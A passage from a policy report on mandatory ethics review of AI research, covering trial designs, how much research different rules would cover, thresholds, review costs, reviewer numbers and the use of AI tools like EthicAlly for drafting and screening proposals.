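The difference between the comparison and statement groups would show the effect of making researchers think about harm, and the difference between the statement and review groups would show what the panel adds. Stanford's survey could not separate these effects. Assessors who did not know which group a project belonged to would compare the original proposal with the finished work and judge whether the team had reduced a serious risk. Several years later, they would check who was using the results and whether anyone had been harmed.

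The number of projects needed depends on what the funder wants to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of projects with the outcome in the two groups being compared. Suppose 15% of teams would reduce a serious risk without review and 30% would do so with it. Each group would then need about 120 projects, or 360 in all. The ESR took about four years to review 160, so several universities would have to take part, but this is well within the reach of a national funder.

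Harm is much harder to study because it is rarer. If one project in 100 led to serious harm and review halved that rate, a trial would need nearly 4,700 projects in each group to detect the difference. Even two groups would require more than 9,000 projects, over two fifths of those that Horizon Europe had selected in all fields by January 2026. A trial could therefore show fairly soon whether review changes research, but it might never show whether review prevents the rarest disasters.

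Researchers might also behave differently because they knew about the trial, and colleagues in different groups would talk to each other. Assigning whole departments instead of individual projects would reduce contact between the groups but require still more projects. A government planning to introduce compulsory review could choose at random which universities started first and compare them with those still waiting.

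Duplicate review would be cheaper and quicker. Every proposal, or a random sample, would go to two panels that could not consult each other. NeurIPS did this for its scientific decisions in 2021, when it sent 882 papers to two separate committees. They reached different decisions on whether to accept the paper in 23% of cases. A conference or funder could do the same with ethics review.

Because two panels can make the same mistake, the organisers should also include invented proposals, some with known dangers and others that sound alarming but are harmless. GAO has suggested mock proposals as a way to evaluate IRBs. The organisers could then measure how many dangers the reviewers caught and how often they delayed safe work. Companies could take part without revealing their own research. One invented proposal could describe a test of an AI agent with a weakness in its containment.

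## Who would be covered, and what would it cost?

Nobody keeps a count of AI research projects, so estimates of how much research mandatory review would cover have to be based on papers, spending or finished models. The estimates vary widely depending on which measure is used.

### How much each model would reach

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted about 258,000 AI papers in computer science for 2024. Of those with a known affiliation, 68% came from universities, 12% from government institutions and 11% from companies.

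Companies account for most spending on AI research in the United States. *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, a table from the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), shows that they spent $62.4 billion of their own funds on AI research and development there in 2023. American universities spent $3.6 billion that year on all of computer and information science, according to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). Both figures are inexact measures of AI research. More than half of the company figure is an adjustment for missing survey answers, and the university figure leaves out AI work in engineering and medical departments. But these errors are unlikely to account for a seventeenfold gap. Company spending also seems to be growing fast, since NCSES put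 it at $29 billion in 2021.

Companies probably spent most of their AI research and development money on development, which a law limited to "research" would not cover. Across all fields, they spent only 20% of their own domestic research and development money on research. If AI is typical, they spent about $12 billion on AI research in 2023, still more than three times the university total.

Two studies of conference papers help show how much AI research funders and conferences could cover if they required ethics review. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses the funding acknowledged in papers at ten top AI conferences. Its figures are minimums, because authors do not always name their funders. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counts 12,026 papers at five leading conferences in 2024.

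The table combines these sources. The "notable" models are 95 systems from 2025 that the research group Epoch AI selected for reasons such as technical advances or frequent citation.

| Who requires review | What the rule would reach |
|---|---|
| US federal funders | 66% of university spending on computer science (2024) |
| All public and non-profit funders | 51% of papers at ten AI conferences, but 36% in machine learning (2018–22) |
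| All universities | 68% of AI papers (2024); 1 notable model, plus 5 made jointly with companies |
| Five leading AI conferences | About 5% of AI papers (2024) |
| The US government, by law | 50 notable models |
| The Chinese government, by law | 30 notable models |

Companies working without a university partner made 87 of the 95 notable models. A rule for universities would cover most published research but almost none of the work that produces the leading systems. Only two of the models came from European countries, so a European law requiring review before research begins would also have reached very few of them.

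A scheme at a single institute covers far less. By late 2024, after about four years, Stanford's ESR had reviewed proposals worth $67 million. The university spent $1.6 billion on research in all fields in the 2024 financial year alone.

Conference review is also becoming a weaker check on companies. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, and suggested that the remaining ones may be "essentially academic research". Stanford HAI reports that the number of company papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code.

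The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally. A law could require companies to declare these systems, but inspectors would still need a way to find undeclared ones.

### What counts as AI research

Any of these rules needs a definition of AI research. The AI Index uses software that compares each paper's title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computer science topics, and it classes 41% of computer science papers as AI. This method is good enough for statistics, but it covers only computer science, so a rule based on it could miss a biologist who builds a powerful new model.

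Including every biologist who works with AI would be just as bad. A sensible rule would cover people who build, adapt or release a model, such as a biologist who trains one to design proteins, because other people can use and misuse the result. It would leave out most people who only use a model. Counting cells in photographs with an existing model, for example, is little different from using statistics software. Some uses are risky too, as the Reddit experiment showed, but that study dealt directly with people, so it was a matter for an ordinary ethics committee.

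Theory papers are easier to deal with, but exempting them would save little work. Coakley and colleagues classed only 6% of the 12,026 papers from 2024 as theoretical, or about 720. Exempting all "basic methods" would save much more work, but could also exempt some surveillance research.

There are too many student projects for any panel to review them all. The software-sharing site GitHub held about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, many of them personal or experimental, and only about 207,000 had ten or more "stars" from other users. American universities usually leave coursework out of IRB review because students do it to learn. An AI rule could do the same until a student wants to publish the work or release the model. A supervisor could then help the student fill in the same short form as everyone else.

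### Drawing the line by topic, risk or size

Even with these exclusions, there would be too many projects to review each one fully. Regulators could select some by topic, by risk, or by the money or computing power involved. The Stanford tool for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic is a borderline case, because someone could also use it to design poisons.

If the rule is a list of topics, whether it covers the project depends on the wording. An entry for "AI that designs toxic chemicals" would leave the project out, because the team wanted only to predict toxicity, while an entry for "AI that predicts toxicity" would include it, along with many routine tools for making drugs safer. China's list of high-risk work has no entry that clearly fits. Researchers can check a list in advance to see whether they need review, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

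If coverage depends on the level of risk, somebody has to judge a project's risk before it gets a full review. The Stanford team had the ESR's examples to guide it. If a form had only asked whether the project was high-risk, the team might honestly have answered no. With good examples, it would probably have answered yes, though another team with a similar tool might not.

A threshold based on computing power would almost certainly miss the project. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A small toxicity model trained for a day on one good graphics chip might need about a millionth of that. A spending threshold of $1 million would also exclude any project that relied on one of HAI's $75,000 seed grants. Thresholds are still useful for large general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance,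 but developers would have to report their figures, because several major companies no longer publish the size of their models or how long they trained them.

The three methods work better together. Everyone who builds, adapts or releases a model could fill in a one-page form that gives examples of common risks. A short list of topics and a computing threshold would send some projects straight to full review, and trained staff would sort the rest. Most teams would write only a page, but someone would have to read all the forms.

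### What ethics committees cost

The best-known figures on the cost of IRBs date from 2005, when Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the median American academic medical centre spent about $740,000 a year on its IRB. Spending ranged from about $170,000 to $4.7 million. Adjusted for inflation, the median would be well over $1 million today.

Review also takes up researchers' time. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported in *Health Services Research* on seeking approval for one observational study at 43 clinics for military veterans. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Their staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process, more than two years of full-time work for one person. One site exempted the study from review, and another rejected it as too risky.

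These figures come from medicine and predate changes to the rules, so they are a poor guide to what reviewing AI research would cost now. But they show how expensive review can become when many committees examine the same project.

The ESR requires much less work. None of the researchers Bernstein and colleagues interviewed thought its one-page statement should be shorter, but nearly all mentioned time constraints that would have kept them from taking part in a more burdensome process.

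### How many reviewers a larger scheme would need

David Magnus, a co-chair of the ESR, said in a Q&A published by the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that the biggest challenge was scaling up the review. He said reviewing 35 or 40 proposals was very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000.

The pilot gives a rough idea of the difference. With two readers each, its 35 seed proposals needed 70 reviews, or 4.7 for each of some 15 panellists. Bernstein and colleagues expected that a first sort by staff, postdoctoral researchers or graduate students could remove about half of the proposals. The number of panellists needed is then

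panellists = proposals × share left after sorting × 2 ÷ 4.7

For 400 proposals, this gives 400 reviews and about 86 panellists.

The same calculation works for a national funder or a conference, with a few more assumptions. The National Science Foundation (NSF) received roughly 40,000 proposals a year in the early 2020s and funded about a quarter of them. The NSF figures in the table are based on the assumption that only the 10,000 proposals it wanted to fund would get an ethics review, and on a guess that a tenth of those involve building AI. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. The ICLR figures are based on the 1,100 papers that its reviewers flagged in 2026, assuming no further sorting.

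| Scheme | Proposals or papers | Left after sorting | Reviews | Panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford pilot, seed grants | 35 | 35 | 70 | 15 |
| Larger university scheme | 400 | 200 | 400 | 86 |
| NSF, AI projects only | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 210 |
| NSF, all fields | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2,100 |
| ICLR, flagged papers | 1,100 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 470 |
| Five leading conferences, accepted papers | 12,026 | 6,013 | 12,026 | 2,600 |
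| NeurIPS, all submissions | 21,575 | 10,800 | 21,600 | 4,600 |

These numbers look high partly because Stanford's panellists each read so few proposals. If the NSF paid people to read 20 each, it would need 500 panellists for all fields instead of 2,100. NeurIPS already recruits about 20,000 scientific reviewers, so it might be able to find another 4,600 people, though many AI researchers would lack the right expertise. Reviewing only flagged papers would require a tenth as many people, but it would miss any problem the scientific reviewers had overlooked.

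The cost in working time is easier to bear. For the NSF's 10,000 proposals in all fields, suppose that:

- all 40,000 applicants spend two hours on a statement, as one Stanford team did on thinking up bad uses for its technology (80,000 hours)
- staff spend half an hour sorting each of the 10,000 proposals (5,000 hours)
- each of the 10,000 reviews takes two hours (20,000 hours)
- 29% of the 10,000 teams have to respond to the panel, as in the pilot, and each exchange takes five hours in all (about 14,000 hours)

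The total is about 119,000 hours. At $100 an hour, this comes to about $12 million, or a little over 0.1% of the NSF's annual budget of roughly $9 billion. The cost could easily be two or three times higher, since several people may work on each statement, but it would still be small compared with the grants.

Applicants account for two thirds of the time, and most of them will not get a grant. The NSF could halve the total by asking for a statement only from the 10,000 applicants it wants to fund, but it would lose some of the benefit of early reflection.

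### Sorting and sharing the work

Sorting by staff would save panellists the most work, but it would also lose some of their advice. Stanford's panellists often pointed out new risks in proposals that they cleared without requiring a reply, and sorting by staff might have kept many of those proposals from reaching them. Bernstein and colleagues would have staff send written comments to the teams they cleared and let those teams ask to consult a faculty member. A funder could check the sorting by sending a random tenth of the cleared proposals to the panel. In a scheme with 400 proposals, the panel would review 20 more proposals and need about nine more members.

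Universities can also accept one another's reviews. If five universities work on a project and each appoints two readers, ten people read the same plan. With mutual recognition, two would be enough. Since January 2020 the Common Rule has required a single IRB for most federally funded studies at more than one American site, partly to avoid experiences like Green's. AI teams might choose the most lenient partner to do the review, but the funder could prevent this by choosing the reviewing university.

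Small institutions could use a shared centre, as small companies can in China. NCSES surveyed 925 American universities and colleges about their research spending. The 244 smallest spenders accounted for 0.14% of the total, while the top 30 accounted for 42%. Having each of the 244 recruit its own panel would make little sense. A regional centre would see more cases and could afford specialists, although its staff would know less about local researchers and the communities near them.

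### AI tools for applicants and reviewers

AI could take over some of the drafting and sorting. EthicAlly, the tool Grohmann built for social scientists, provides some evidence for this. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 language model, with detailed instructions on ethical principles and the rules of the researcher's country.

Grohmann tested the tool on 25 invented proposals, each with an ethical problem planted in it. In one, a surgeon planned to interview patients on the surgeon's own ward. The consent procedure looked sound, but the tool flagged that patients might not feel free to refuse the doctor treating them. The tool found 24 of the 25 problems. It missed the one in a plan to encourage homeless people to take jobs. Grohmann considered the plan an attempt to make them conform, but many human reviewers would probably also have passed it.

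This is a promising result from a small test. The same person designed the tool, chose the problems and judged the answers. Because every proposal contained a problem, the test could not show how often the tool would wrongly flag harmless research. The problems also came from social science, so the result is little evidence of how well the tool would identify harm from published models. Newer language models are more capable and would probably do better, but they need the same kind of test on AI proposals.

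Grohmann wants such tools to help applicants, not replace committees. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues went further in 2024, proposing that institutions could train language models on their committees' past decisions. Grohmann objects that such a model could learn a committee's prejudices, for example against interview-based research. It might also give different answers about the same proposal on different days, though human reviewers do that too. Porsdam Mann's group recognised that committee members might think less carefully if they believed the software had done the hard work.

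If applicants and reviewers both rely on AI, the process could become almost entirely automatic. Grohmann's test did this on a small scale, with ChatGPT writing the proposals and Claude reviewing them. In a real scheme, one model might write a team's list of risks and a similar model might approve it. Both could miss the same danger, and nobody on the team would have thought about it, even though the paperwork would look better than before.

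A funder could reduce this risk by letting software check that forms are complete and suggest extra risks, but never clear a project by itself. It could also replace written replies with a short meeting for teams that the panel does not clear immediately, as Bernstein and colleagues suggest. A team that had left the thinking to a chatbot would find it harder to answer questions in person. If two panellists met each of the 2,900 or so NSF teams for half an hour, the meetings would take about 2,900 hours of panellists' time, well within the 14,000 hours already allowed for these exchanges.
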